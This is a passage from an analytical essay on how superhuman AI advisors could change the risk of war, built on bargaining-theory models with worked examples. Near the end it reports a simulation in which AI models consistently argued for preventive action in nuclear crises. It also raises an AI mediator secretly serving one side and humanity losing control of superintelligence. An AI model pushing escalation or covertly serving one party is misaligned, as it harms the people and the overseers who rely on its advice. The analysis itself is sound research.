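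Leaders can also get the answer they want from an honest advisor by asking only some of the questions. A president could get a good answer to "How do we destroy Iran's navy?" without learning whether Iran's government will fall. According to the Jerusalem Post, Pentagon presentations of more "decisive" options finally persuaded Trump. Brenner expects governments to have several competing AI systems that seldom agree, in which case a president could choose the one that gives the answer he wants.

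Leaders could also trust an advisor too much. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They think this bias will get worse as people come to see AI as more human, and that leaders may feel less responsible for a decision to fight. They argue this partly on the grounds that language models only imitate reasoning, which would be a poor description of an advisor that forecast better than the best experts. Deferring to such an advisor about the odds would usually be sensible. Problems would arise if the president also let it decide what the strait was worth, or if everyone stopped checking its advice and missed its rare mistakes.

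The Iran case can't show which danger is greater, because the warnings came from people rather than an AI. The answer may also vary by leader, and a rival could try to influence it. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that adversaries of a state with good AI will attack human judgment by spreading disinformation and dividing the state's public and allies. Even if B's advisor can't fool A's, it can still suggest ways to make A's president doubt A's advisor.

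### When only one leader listens

Suppose A and B have equally good advisors, and both correctly put A's chance of winning at 0.6 and B's at 0.4. A's president believes this. B's president splits the difference between the advisor and the generals and puts B's chance at 0.55. B therefore expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from a war and will reject any deal that gives A more than 0.55. If A's advisor correctly predicts this, it will tell A to ask for no more than 0.55. A deal at 0.55 would still give A more than the 0.5 it expects from war, so the two can settle.

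But B has gained from its president's stubbornness, because it keeps at least 0.45 of the strait, whereas a president who listened might have had to accept as little as 0.3. Leaders therefore have a reason to ignore their advisors, or to pretend to ignore them.

A's understanding can make up for B's error only if the error is fairly small. If B's president sticks to the generals' estimate of 0.7, the bargaining range disappears, as in the original example. Even if A's president knew exactly what mistake B was making, no offer that B would accept would be better for A than fighting.

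## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Suppose both presidents accept everything their advisors tell them, and neither advisor makes a reasoning mistake. Both presidents put A's chance of winning at 0.6. A still doesn't know how much a war would hurt B, but B does. B's government may be able to bear heavy losses, or its treasury may be empty and its army close to mutiny.

Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain why two states fight, because they could tell each other what they would accept and avoid the losses of a war. He thinks the obstacle is that each state wants to avoid war but also wants a good share of what is in dispute, which gives it a reason to mislead the other.

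### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Suppose A made a more generous offer whenever B claimed to be ready for a long war. B would then make the claim whether or not it was true. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the claim and makes the same offer whatever B says. Fearon proves this for a simple bargaining model, in which such statements don't change the risk of war as long as A doesn't choose its offer at random.

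Honest warnings fail for the same reason. On July 18, 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

States can also have reason to hide their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. He had better information, because Japanese spies had studied Russia's forces in the region and Japan's leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own untested army. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it didn't believe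 Japan would dare to attack. Fearon points out that Japan, like B with its minefield, couldn't correct this mistake, because Russia would either have doubted what Japan said or prepared for the attack.

David Lindsey (2015) is less pessimistic about credibility. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, he argues that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities convincingly without sacrificing much. If so, states may withhold this information mainly because secrecy helps them win.

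To convince A that it is tough, B must do something a weaker state would not want to copy. Fearon's examples of such costly signals include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. Signals that create a real danger of war are especially convincing, because a state that is ready to fight fears that danger less. But if B's president calls up the reserves and vows on television never to yield, B will find it harder to back down, so the signal may make war more likely even if it corrects A's misperception.

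Some states even use war as a signal. Fearon suggests that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show that it is hard to subdue.

An AI advisor could help B find a signal that a weak state wouldn't copy and that requires as little sacrifice or risk as possible. B would still have to sacrifice or risk something, because otherwise A would have no reason to believe the signal.

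### When the best advice is to risk a war

A made-up example shows how a war can start without any error. As before, A wins with probability 0.6, war is worth 0.5 to A, and a tough B loses 0.1 from the costs of war, which makes war worth 0.3 to B. If B is weak, war costs it 0.3 and is worth 0.1 to it. A makes one final offer, and B accepts anything at least as good as war.

A has two sensible choices. It can offer B 0.3, which B always accepts, and keep 0.7. Or it can offer B 0.1. A weak B accepts this and A keeps 0.9, but a tough B fights and A gets 0.5. If q is the chance that B is weak, the low offer gives A 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) on average. That is more than 0.7 whenever q is above one half.

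Suppose A's advisor has studied all the evidence and correctly puts q at 0.6. The low offer is worth 0.74 on average and the safe offer 0.7, so a perfect advisor recommends the low offer, even though it carries a 40% chance of war. If war comes, historians may write that A misjudged B's resolve, even though A knew the odds and nobody could have estimated them better from the same evidence.

The gamble becomes more tempting as A's cost of war falls. If fighting cost A only 0.02, the low offer would be A's better choice whenever q was above 0.375. Fearon proves more generally that if A can't learn B's cost of war and A's own cost is low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war, even though both sides agree about who would probably win.

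### How better information can raise the risk

Now suppose the chance that B is weak is 45%. A makes the safe offer and war never happens.

A then acquires a better advisor, which studies B's borrowing and troop morale. It still can't tell for certain whether B is weak, but half the time it leads A to raise its estimate of the chance that B is weak to 70%, and half the time to lower it to 20%. The two average 45%, as they should if the advisor is well calibrated. At 70%, A makes the low offer and faces a 30% chance of war. At 20%, it makes the safe offer. The overall risk of war has risen from 0 to 15%.

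| What A knows about B | A's offer to B | Risk of war | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% chance of weakness | 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 70% or 20% chance, equally often | 0.1 at 70%, 0.3 at 20% | 15% | 0.74 |
| Whether B is weak or tough | 0.1 if weak, 0.3 if tough | 0 | 0.79 |

A gains 0.04 on average from the improved advisor, so it would want one despite the extra wars. B loses 0.07 on average because a weak B now often gets 0.1 instead of 0.3.

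Better information can also make war less likely. If A starts out 60% sure that B is weak, it already gambles, and the risk of war is 40%. Suppose an advisor moves A's estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The risk falls to 5%, because A now gambles only when its estimate is 90%. In this example, more information about B can raise the risk of war only if A was playing safe before, when the risk was zero. If A was already gambling, the risk falls or stays the same. Partial improvements in information are therefore most dangerous for rivals that have kept the peace out of caution.

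*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) finds a similar effect when a state is unsure of its own strength rather than its rival's resolve. The state starts with no idea of its chance of winning, then receives a piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report. The stronger the state is, the more likely the news is to be good. If the two sides' war costs add up to 0.2, the risk of war without any news is as high as 80% because the state knows so little. After bad news, the state demands less, but its rival is now more likely to be strong, and the risk rises to 84%.

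However, Fey's formulas put the risk after good news at about 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk falls to about 76%, whereas in the strait example it rises. Fey also shows that the risk goes to zero with enough news. But for any fixed number of reports, most of the possible sets of reports would raise the risk if war costs were low enough.

The historical evidence is mixed too. Fey cites one study that found little support for the idea that battles end wars by informing both sides, and another that found preliminary support for the claim that less uncertainty means less conflict. One reason clear results are hard to get, according to *War Is in the Error Term*, is that uncertainty accompanies both war and peace.

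### Could a neutral AI mediator hear both sides' secrets?

If A and B are afraid to reveal their secrets to each other, they might confide in a neutral AI mediator, which would keep the secrets confidential and propose a settlement. The results in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) apply to any mediator that has to rely on what the parties tell it, though the paper doesn't study AI. It examines when some set of bargaining rules can guarantee peace, provided that either side can always fight instead of accepting a deal.

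A theorem called the revelation principle lets us study all possible bargaining rules without checking each set separately. For any given set of rules, we can imagine a machine to which each side reports its secrets. The machine calculates how two states with those secrets would have bargained under the rules, and imposes the same outcome. If each side was already bargaining as well as it could, it has no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the machine bargain for it as if its secrets were different. So if no such machine can both give the two sides reason to report honestly and always avoid war, no form of negotiation can always avoid war.

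Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the private information is about. In the 1930s, Britain knew roughly how strong Germany was but not how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would defend itself but not how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

When the only private information is about resolve, as in the British case, the mediator can keep the peace by ignoring what the parties say and dividing the strait according to the odds of victory, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If both sides accept those odds, each does better than it would by fighting, even if its costs of war are low. But a procedure that always keeps the peace can't give more resolved states better terms. If it did, less resolved states would exaggerate their resolve, and without some risk of war nothing would deter them.

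A might also refuse to use the mediator. When B is 60% likely to be weak, A expects 0.74 from the low offer and only 0.6 from the mediator's split. Even if the mediator gave A 0.7, the most a tough B would let A have, A would do better on average by risking the low offer.

Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose A has secret submarines and B has secret mines, each with probability 0.5. If only one side has its secret weapon, that side wins with probability 0.8. Otherwise each side has a 0.5 chance. If A has submarines but doesn't know whether B has mines, it puts its chance of winning at 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. It would lose 0.1 from the war itself, so it won't settle for less than 0.55. For the same reason, B won't settle for less than 0.55 if it has mines.

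The mediator can't give less to a side that has no secret weapon, because that side would claim to have one. So the mediator would have to give each side an average of 0.55 of the strait, which adds up to more than the whole. No bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in this case.

In general, peace cannot be guaranteed if the chances of winning, as estimated by the strongest possible version of each side, add up to more than 1 plus the two sides' costs of war. Here they add up to 1.3, and the limit is 1.2. If war cost each side 0.15, an even split would be enough to keep the peace. An outside power could also make up the shortfall by paying each side 0.05. Fey and Ramsay consider such subsidies but warn that they might have to be nearly as large as the prize when the costs of war are low.

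This result rules out a guarantee of peace, but a good mediator might still make war rare. The result also assumes that the mediator can't check what it hears. If A and B let an AI inspect their naval networks, it could look for the submarines and mines itself, and lying would be much less useful. Both governments might accept an AI inspector more readily than a human one, because they could erase its memory afterwards.

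But each government would have to be sure the AI wasn't secretly working for the other. The proposal could also reveal what the mediator had seen. If A has submarines and the mediator offers it only half the strait, A can infer that B has mines and start sweeping them, so even a truthful disclosure could make war more attractive.

### Secrets that leave traces

A's advisor might be able to work out B's secrets without B's help. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, treats this as one of the main uncertainties about AI. It distinguishes social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, such as an unpublished algorithm or a trick of weapons physics.

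An AI might infer social secrets from patterns in how people behave. The paper suggests that in the extreme case it might roughly reconstruct a private meeting that nobody had spied on or leaked. An AI might also rediscover technological secrets through its own research. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years before it appeared in the open literature. A capable enough AI could have discovered it independently.

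B can do little to stop A from rediscovering a technological secret, because it can't change the laws of physics or mathematics. But B can plant misleading evidence about its resolve. In the strait example, a weak B that passes for a tough one gets 0.3 instead of 0.1, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to fool A's advisor. B's own advisor could help, for example by secretly propping up the price of B's bonds.

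A's advisor would expect this, so it would give little weight to any trace that B could have faked for less than 0.2, and more to evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as years of spending on shelters and ammunition. Such evidence works like a costly signal, although B may never have meant to send one. B would also have to keep its deception consistent across every trace that a superhuman advisor could find. AI would therefore probably make lying harder and deter some weak states from trying it, but a state with enough at stake would still try.

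Pruet and colleagues also discuss traps, which are moves that look attractive to a state unless it plans far enough ahead to see the danger. A state whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that its rival can't avoid. Equally capable advisors would remove much of this advantage. AI could also make existing secrets harder to keep, but it could create new ones, because a rival may be unable to see discoveries made inside a small data center.

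### When a state doesn't know its own resolve

A's advisor also can't discover B's resolve if B doesn't know it yet. How much B will endure may depend on how its public reacts to the first thousand deaths. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that doesn't know its own strength or costs of war unless it spends resources to find out. It could hold a secret military exercise, or gauge the political damage a war would do at home, as American administrations privately tried to do before the wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

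Such ignorance can be fairly safe if both sides share it. Suppose A and B both think B is 60% likely to be weak. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18 to B on average. A offers 0.18, B accepts and there is no war. Now suppose B's advisor privately tells it whether it is weak or tough, and A knows that B has been told. A must again choose between the safe offer and the low one. It chooses the low one, which B rejects if it is tough, so the advisor has raised the chance of war from zero to 40% just by informing B about its own strength.

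In the model of Gibilisco and colleagues, war is most likely when it is moderately hard for B to learn its own strength. If it is too hard, B doesn't try, and the two sides settle. If it is easy, A can be sure that B knows its own strength and can plan for that, although some risk of war remains. When it is moderately hard, A can't tell whether B knows, and may make an offer that a weak B rejects only because it doesn't know it is weak.

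AI advisors would make it easier for states to assess themselves. For states that now find this too difficult, the change could raise the risk of war before lowering it. In the strait example, the risk would disappear if A's advisor also learned what B's advisor had learned about B. But when B is weak, it has a strong incentive to keep A from finding out.

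## Whether two excellent advisors would agree on who would win

The examples about resolve assumed that both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that crises are more likely to end in war when the two sides disagree about their relative power. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), count such disagreement among the most widely accepted explanations of war. If Blainey was right, two advisors that made the two sides' estimates agree would remove a major cause of war.

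### How far apart the estimates can be

No deal satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the two costs of war, as the example of B's generals showed. For instance, if each side puts its chance at 0.7 and war costs each 0.1, each demands at least 0.6 of the strait.

Fey and Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism doesn't require either side to be confident of victory, only that their estimates be inconsistent. In 1904, Russia was nearly certain it would win and Japan thought its chances were even, so their estimates added up to nearly 1.5. For any deal to satisfy both, the costs of war would have had to equal almost half the value of the prize. Jervis adds that the Japanese navy expected to lose half its forces.

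The advisors therefore don't have to agree perfectly. With costs of 0.1 each, a deal still exists if their estimates of A's chance differ by less than 20 percentage points. But if each side's cost falls to 0.02, a gap of five points can rule out every deal.

### How overconfident people are

In a 2006 war-game experiment, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues asked players to predict how they would rank among 200 participants. Players who started wars had predicted, on average, that they would finish 60th, compared with 75th for those who avoided war. Since the real ranks had to average about 100, the players as a whole overrated themselves. The aggressive players did so more, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst.

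Real officials are overconfident too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected over 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they called 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

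One part of the survey bears directly on mutual optimism. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false.

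If two general staffs each overestimated their own side's chance of winning by 0.05 when asking "Will we win?", their estimates would add up to 1.1 even if they had identical information. There would still be a deal that both sides preferred to war if war cost each of them 0.1, but not if it cost each less than 0.05.

These were quick answers to a survey, and most of the questions were about facts rather than the future (though the officials' forecasts were even more overconfident). Careful staff work may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. The bias also seems easy to reduce. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. A superhuman advisor should be able to correct this bias easily.

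### Why honest forecasters should agree

Two well-calibrated advisors could still disagree because they would have different information. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) showed that such disagreements can't last under certain conditions.

Aumann proved that two people's estimates must be equal if two conditions hold. The first is a common prior, which means that they would give the same odds if they had the same information. The second is that their current estimates are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

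He illustrates this with a coin that may be weighted. Two people regard every possible weighting as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, they might still disagree after one exchange, but they would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised estimates.

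The advisors of A and B could in principle do the same without handing over any secret files, although each side might infer secrets from the other's numbers. But Aumann's two people have to trust each other. B gets a better deal if A thinks B is strong, so A can't take B's number at face value.

Agreement doesn't always require a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies two forecasters, such as a doctor and an AI model, who exchange predictions about one case after another and learn the right answer after each. Each forecaster only has to be right on average, given its own current prediction and the other's latest one. Their predictions then come within 0.1 of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1,000 messages, which two AI systems could exchange far more easily than diplomats could. However, this result requires a long series of cases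 with known answers, and A and B may fight over the strait only once.

### Can two rational states both choose war?

Fey and Ramsay argue that the two sides could correct their optimism without exchanging estimates, because a rival's willingness to fight is itself evidence. They explain this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They bet only if both agree to. The higher number wins, and each pays a small fee for betting, win or lose.

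Suppose Alice rolls a 4. It beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two, so a bet looks good. But Bob can make the same calculation, so he will bet only if he has at least a 4, and then Alice can't win. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6, and so should Bob. But then a 5 can only tie or lose, so each should bet only with a 6. Two 6s tie, and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever bets.

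In a crisis, the dice correspond to secret reports about each side's forces, and the fee corresponds to the cost of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that two rational states with a common prior can't both choose war in the expectation of doing better than they would by settling. If B knows its own forces and is willing to fight, A should lower its estimate of its own chances. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the two sides start with different priors.

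Slantchev and Tarar reject one of the assumptions behind this proof. In Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can prevent a war by choosing to negotiate, just as Alice can decline to bet, and the other side must accept the settlement. Real states can't impose a settlement on a rival that would rather fight. If the settlement leaves B with 0.2 and war is worth 0.3 to it, B will attack even if A wants to negotiate. A can keep the peace only by offering more, and it may choose not to in the hope that B is weak.

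Slantchev and Tarar also point out that a weak state gains nothing by pretending to want a bet, but may gain a lot by pretending to want a war. B's apparent willingness to fight is therefore weaker evidence than Bob's willingness to bet.

Fey and Ramsay argued that if A gambles on a low offer and B rejects it, A learns that B is strong and would want to offer more. They argued that if a hotline connected the two leaders, A would call, and the war would not happen. Slantchev and Tarar reply that A might still prefer to gamble if B could have more than two levels of strength.

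Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and A thinks these are equally likely. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A does best by offering B 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. B refuses, and A unexpectedly gets to make one more offer. A now knows that B's chance is either 0.5 or 0.75. An offer of 0.65 would guarantee peace and leave A with 0.35, but an offer of 0.4 would give A 0.375 on average. A therefore offers 0.4, and B fights if its chance is 0.75.

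Each side of the debate is partly right about this example. At first A put its own chance of winning at 0.5 on average. If B's chance was really 0.75, the two estimates added up to 1.25, too high for any deal to satisfy both sides. B's refusal then lowered A's estimate to 0.375, much as Fey and Ramsay would expect, and the sum fell to 1.125. There were now deals that both sides preferred to war, but A risked war to try for a better one. An advisor can correct its government's excessive optimism and still recommend an offer that leads to war.

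In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) later studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. They found that the possibility of optimism on one side is enough to create some risk of war, and that even two pessimists may fight.

In one of their examples, each state has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. A sound state beats a weak one 65% of the time, and all other matchups are even. Peace gives each side half the prize. A sound state that knows nothing about its rival puts its chance of winning at 0.55. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.45 to that state, so it prefers peace.

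Now suppose A expects B to attack whenever B is sound. A's decision then matters only if B is weak, because a sound B will start a war anyway. Against a weak B, war is worth 0.55 to a sound A, so a sound A attacks. B reasons the same way, and war breaks out unless both sides are weak. The two could also stay at peace if each expected the other to do so. In the dice game, a rival's willingness to fight is a sign of strength and discourages fighting, but here a rival's restraint is a sign of weakness and invites an attack. Drawing better inferences from a rival's behavior therefore doesn't always favor peace.

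### What would bring the advisors together or keep them apart

Two advisors that learned mostly from the same histories, military manuals and news would start with nearly the same prior beliefs. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people's beliefs should differ only when their information differs. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree anyway, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Harsanyi's view may fit two AI systems with similar training better than two general staffs. Long records of accurate forecasts would also give each side less reason to suspect the other's advisor of bias.

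Good advisors on both sides would also strengthen the inference in the dice game. A learns little about B's strength from B's willingness to fight if B's leaders are careless. But if they listen to an excellent advisor and are still willing to fight, A should consider that the advisor may have seen something A hasn't. A can draw this inference only if it knows how good B's advisor is.

Secrets would make the two estimates disagree, but the effect depends on what B is hiding. If B conceals its minefield, A overestimates its own chance of winning while B's estimate accounts for the mines, so the sum of the two estimates rises, creating mutual optimism. If B is weak but convinces A that it is strong, A's estimate falls, which lowers the sum and reduces mutual optimism.

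Differences in doctrine could matter even if the two sides shared every fact. Suppose both rely on large fleets of AI-controlled drones, and no past battle shows how two such fleets would fight. Both advisors calculate that A, the attacker, would win with probability 0.9 if drones favor the attacker and 0.3 if they favor the defender. A's advisor thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so it puts A's chance at 0.6. B's advisor has adopted its navy's belief in coastal defense and thinks there is only a 10% chance that drones favor the attacker, so it puts A's chance at 0.36 and B's at 0.64. Each side's estimate of its own chance adds up to a total of 1.24, so if war costs each side 0.1, no deal is acceptable to both.

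Neither advisor could easily prove the other wrong. Jervis observes that only war can reveal the true military balance. Even then, a single war wouldn't show whether A's chance of winning had been 0.6 or 0.36. More training data might not help either, because the synthetic data that developers generate to supplement real data mimics historical data, as Brenner notes. The advisors could propose field trials to settle the question, but if each side ran its trials in secret, it would only gain more private information.

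### When both advisors make the same mistake

Advisors with similar training may also have the same blind spots, as human experts often do. Jervis notes that in 1940 few people expected Germany's blitzkrieg to defeat France.

A shared mistake about who would win need not cause a war. Suppose both advisors put A's chance at 0.6 when it is really 0.3. The two sides can still agree to give A 0.6 of the strait, though B gets less than it could have demanded. The danger is that one side will discover the mistake first. If B's advisor does, B will put its own chance at 0.7 and refuse to accept less than 0.6 of the strait. A's advisor still puts A's chance at 0.6, so the two estimates add up to 1.3 and no bargaining range is left.

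A shared mistake about the cost of war is dangerous from the start. Suppose both advisors expect a short war, as Europe's leaders did in 1914, and put each side's cost at 0.02 when it is really 0.2. They agree about the odds, but they think a deal is better than war for both sides only if it gives A between 0.58 and 0.62, when the true range is 0.4 to 0.8. Making a low offer that risks war also looks much safer to A than it is.

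Brenner argues that if a government's competing AI systems ever reached a consensus, surprise would become more likely. Agreement between rival states' advisors could be even more misleading. If A learned that B's advisor had separately reached the same conclusion as A's advisor, A might take this as strong confirmation. But if both advisors drew that conclusion from the same training data, their agreement would add little evidence for it.

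## Commitment problems and preventive war when both sides see ahead

Suppose the two advisors give the same odds on a war and correctly predict what each side would lose in it and how strong A and B will be in the coming years. A commitment problem could still cause a war over the strait, as the naval-base example showed, even though the governments understand each other perfectly and mistakes and secrets can no longer cause one.

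### How a shift in power leads to war

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) studies states that know everything about each other. He thinks theories based on private information explain long wars poorly. After a few years of civil war, for example, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination quite well, yet they keep fighting.

His argument works even if the states consider only two years. This time, A is the side that will weaken. The strait is worth 1 each year. If the two fight now, A wins with probability 0.8, the winner keeps the strait for both years, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. War now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B.

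B is growing stronger. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole strait this year, worth 1. Next year, B will give A only what A could get by fighting then, which is A's chance of winning minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. If A's chance has fallen to 0.7, A gets 0.6 next year, so peace can be worth up to 1.6 over the two years, which is enough for the two to settle. If A's chance has fallen to 0.2, A gets only 0.1 next year, so peace is worth at most 1.1. That is less than A expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

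A deal that gave A 0.8 of the strait in each year would leave A with 1.6 in total and B with 0.4, which is better than this war for both. But B could get 0.7 by fighting next year, compared with 0.2 under the deal, so A can't expect B to keep its word.

These figures assume that B makes next year's offer and concedes no more than it must. If A made the offer, it could demand more, and peace would be worth up to 1.8 to A after the small fall and up to 1.3 after the steep one. A would still attack after the steep fall, because 1.3 is less than 1.5.

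Under Powell's general rule, no believable promise can prevent war if the rising side would gain more by waiting to fight than both sides together would save by not fighting at all. In the steep case, B could get 0.3 by fighting now and 0.7 by fighting next year. That gain of 0.4 is larger than the 0.2 the war would destroy.

Under this rule, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. Powell considers a contest with no end date, in which the declining side makes the offers and both sides care a great deal about the future. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a sudden shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of victory leads to war. If war would destroy a third, the shift must exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

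Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When striking first improves the odds of victory, a state that keeps negotiating immediately worsens its own odds by giving its rival the chance to strike first. Concessions can also shift power. If A gave up an island whose guns control the strait, B could use the island to demand the rest. A can make a series of concessions peacefully if each shifts power only slightly, but it may fight rather than make one that abruptly shifts the balance of power.

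Sometimes a president, rather than a country, expects to lose power. Suppose A would win a war over the strait with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the strait's value. If A acted as a single person, it would accept any share above 0.48, and B would concede up to 0.68. But A's president has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. Whoever governs A gets 80% of the country's share, and the opposition gets the rest. The president does better by fighting unless A gets at least 0.71, which is more than B will concede. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the president a bigger share after leaving office, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise. An advisor that accurately forecast the president's political future would make the temptation to fight clearer.

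### Two effects of foresight

Suppose A doesn't know whether its decline will be small or steep. If it thinks the chance of a steep decline is 10%, peace is worth 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.55, so A waits. At 20%, peace is worth as much as war, and above 20%, A attacks.

An accurate advisor can therefore cause a war or prevent one. If A's leaders think the steep fall is only 10% likely and the advisor shows them that it is certain, they attack while they can still win. But if A's generals put the chance at 50% and the advisor shows that it is 5%, A no longer has a reason to fight.

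The overall effect depends on what A believed before it had the advisor. The table assumes that A's initial belief is well calibrated and that the advisor always knows which fall is coming.

| A's initial belief in a steep fall | Risk of war without the advisor | Risk of war with the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

The risk rises if A was keeping the peace and falls if A was already going to fight, as with better information about a rival's resolve. If A makes next year's offer, the threshold rises from 20% to 60%, so A will tolerate much more fear before it attacks.

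Leaders have both overestimated and underestimated coming shifts in power, so it's hard to say whether accurate forecasts would more often calm or alarm them. The German leaders who feared in 1914 that Russia would soon outgrow them would have wanted a superhuman forecast of Russian power, but whether it calmed them would have depended on how much growth it predicted.

With symmetric advisors, B's advisor could also see the danger and warn B that A was about to attack, and B could look for a concession to make. In the steep case, handing over the whole strait this year isn't enough, so B has to make its own rise smaller or slower, if it can.

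### When the rising state has a choice

The analysis so far assumes that B grows stronger no matter what either state does. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war next year will fall to 0.2 if B builds a new missile force and to 0.7 if it doesn't. If A can see exactly what B is doing, B knows that building the missiles will lead to war, which is worth 0.3 to B. Without the missiles, B can avoid war by giving A 0.9 of the strait this year and 0.6 next year, which leaves B with 0.5 in total. The threat of preventive war therefore deters B from building the missiles, and A never has to carry it out.

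The danger arises when A can't see whether B is building missiles. B may then build them in secret, hoping to finish before A finds out. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. With the figures above, A has reason to attack if it thinks there is just over a 20% chance that B is building.

This supports the hopeful argument, because an advisor that reliably detected secret military programs would remove both B's temptation to build in secret and A's reason to attack on suspicion. But the same advisor could cause a war if it detected a shift in power that B couldn't stop, such as one from faster population growth. It would also have to detect programs early. If it discovered the missiles a week before they were ready, B would have little time to dismantle them, and A would have little time to check that B had done so.

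B must also be willing to give up the investment. A missile force has few other uses, so it is easier to give up than a technology that could also cure diseases and make the country rich.

### The race for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than that. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

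A state that expected this would be in A's position, able to do its rival great harm today but aware that it might be helpless in a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists preventive war as one of three dangers of racing to build superintelligence, along with the rival winning the race and humanity losing control of the AI.

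Pruet and colleagues argue that much depends on whether AI improves gradually or abruptly as states spend more on it. They imagine one state ahead in AI and another permanently behind. The leader can race on or agree to keep rough parity, and the lagging state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead suddenly becomes a decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to attack. In the strait example, the gradual case corresponds to A's chance slipping to 0.7, and the abrupt case to its dropping to 0.2.

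They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary in others. This may be the hardest case to judge, because a spike in chemistry might barely affect the military balance while a spike in codebreaking might upset it suddenly. An advisor that could tell the two apart would prevent some needless alarm.

In every case, the leading state wants to stay ahead, because AI is valuable even to a country with no enemies. This weakens Debs and Monteiro's argument that a visible threat of war will deter a state from making a dangerous investment. B may lose little by giving up a missile force, but it could lose much of its future growth by giving up advanced AI.

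The state that is ahead might also be the one to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be strong enough to attack without heavy losses. It also expects to lose its monopoly, so it is the declining side even though it is ahead.

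Rivals with equally good advisors are probably close in AI capability, at least for now. That rules out a lasting monopoly on superhuman advice, but either side could still fear the other's next breakthrough. AI advisors might also tend toward preventive reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises, and in every game built around a change in power, AI models argued for acting before the balance shifted.

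### Would a state really attack?

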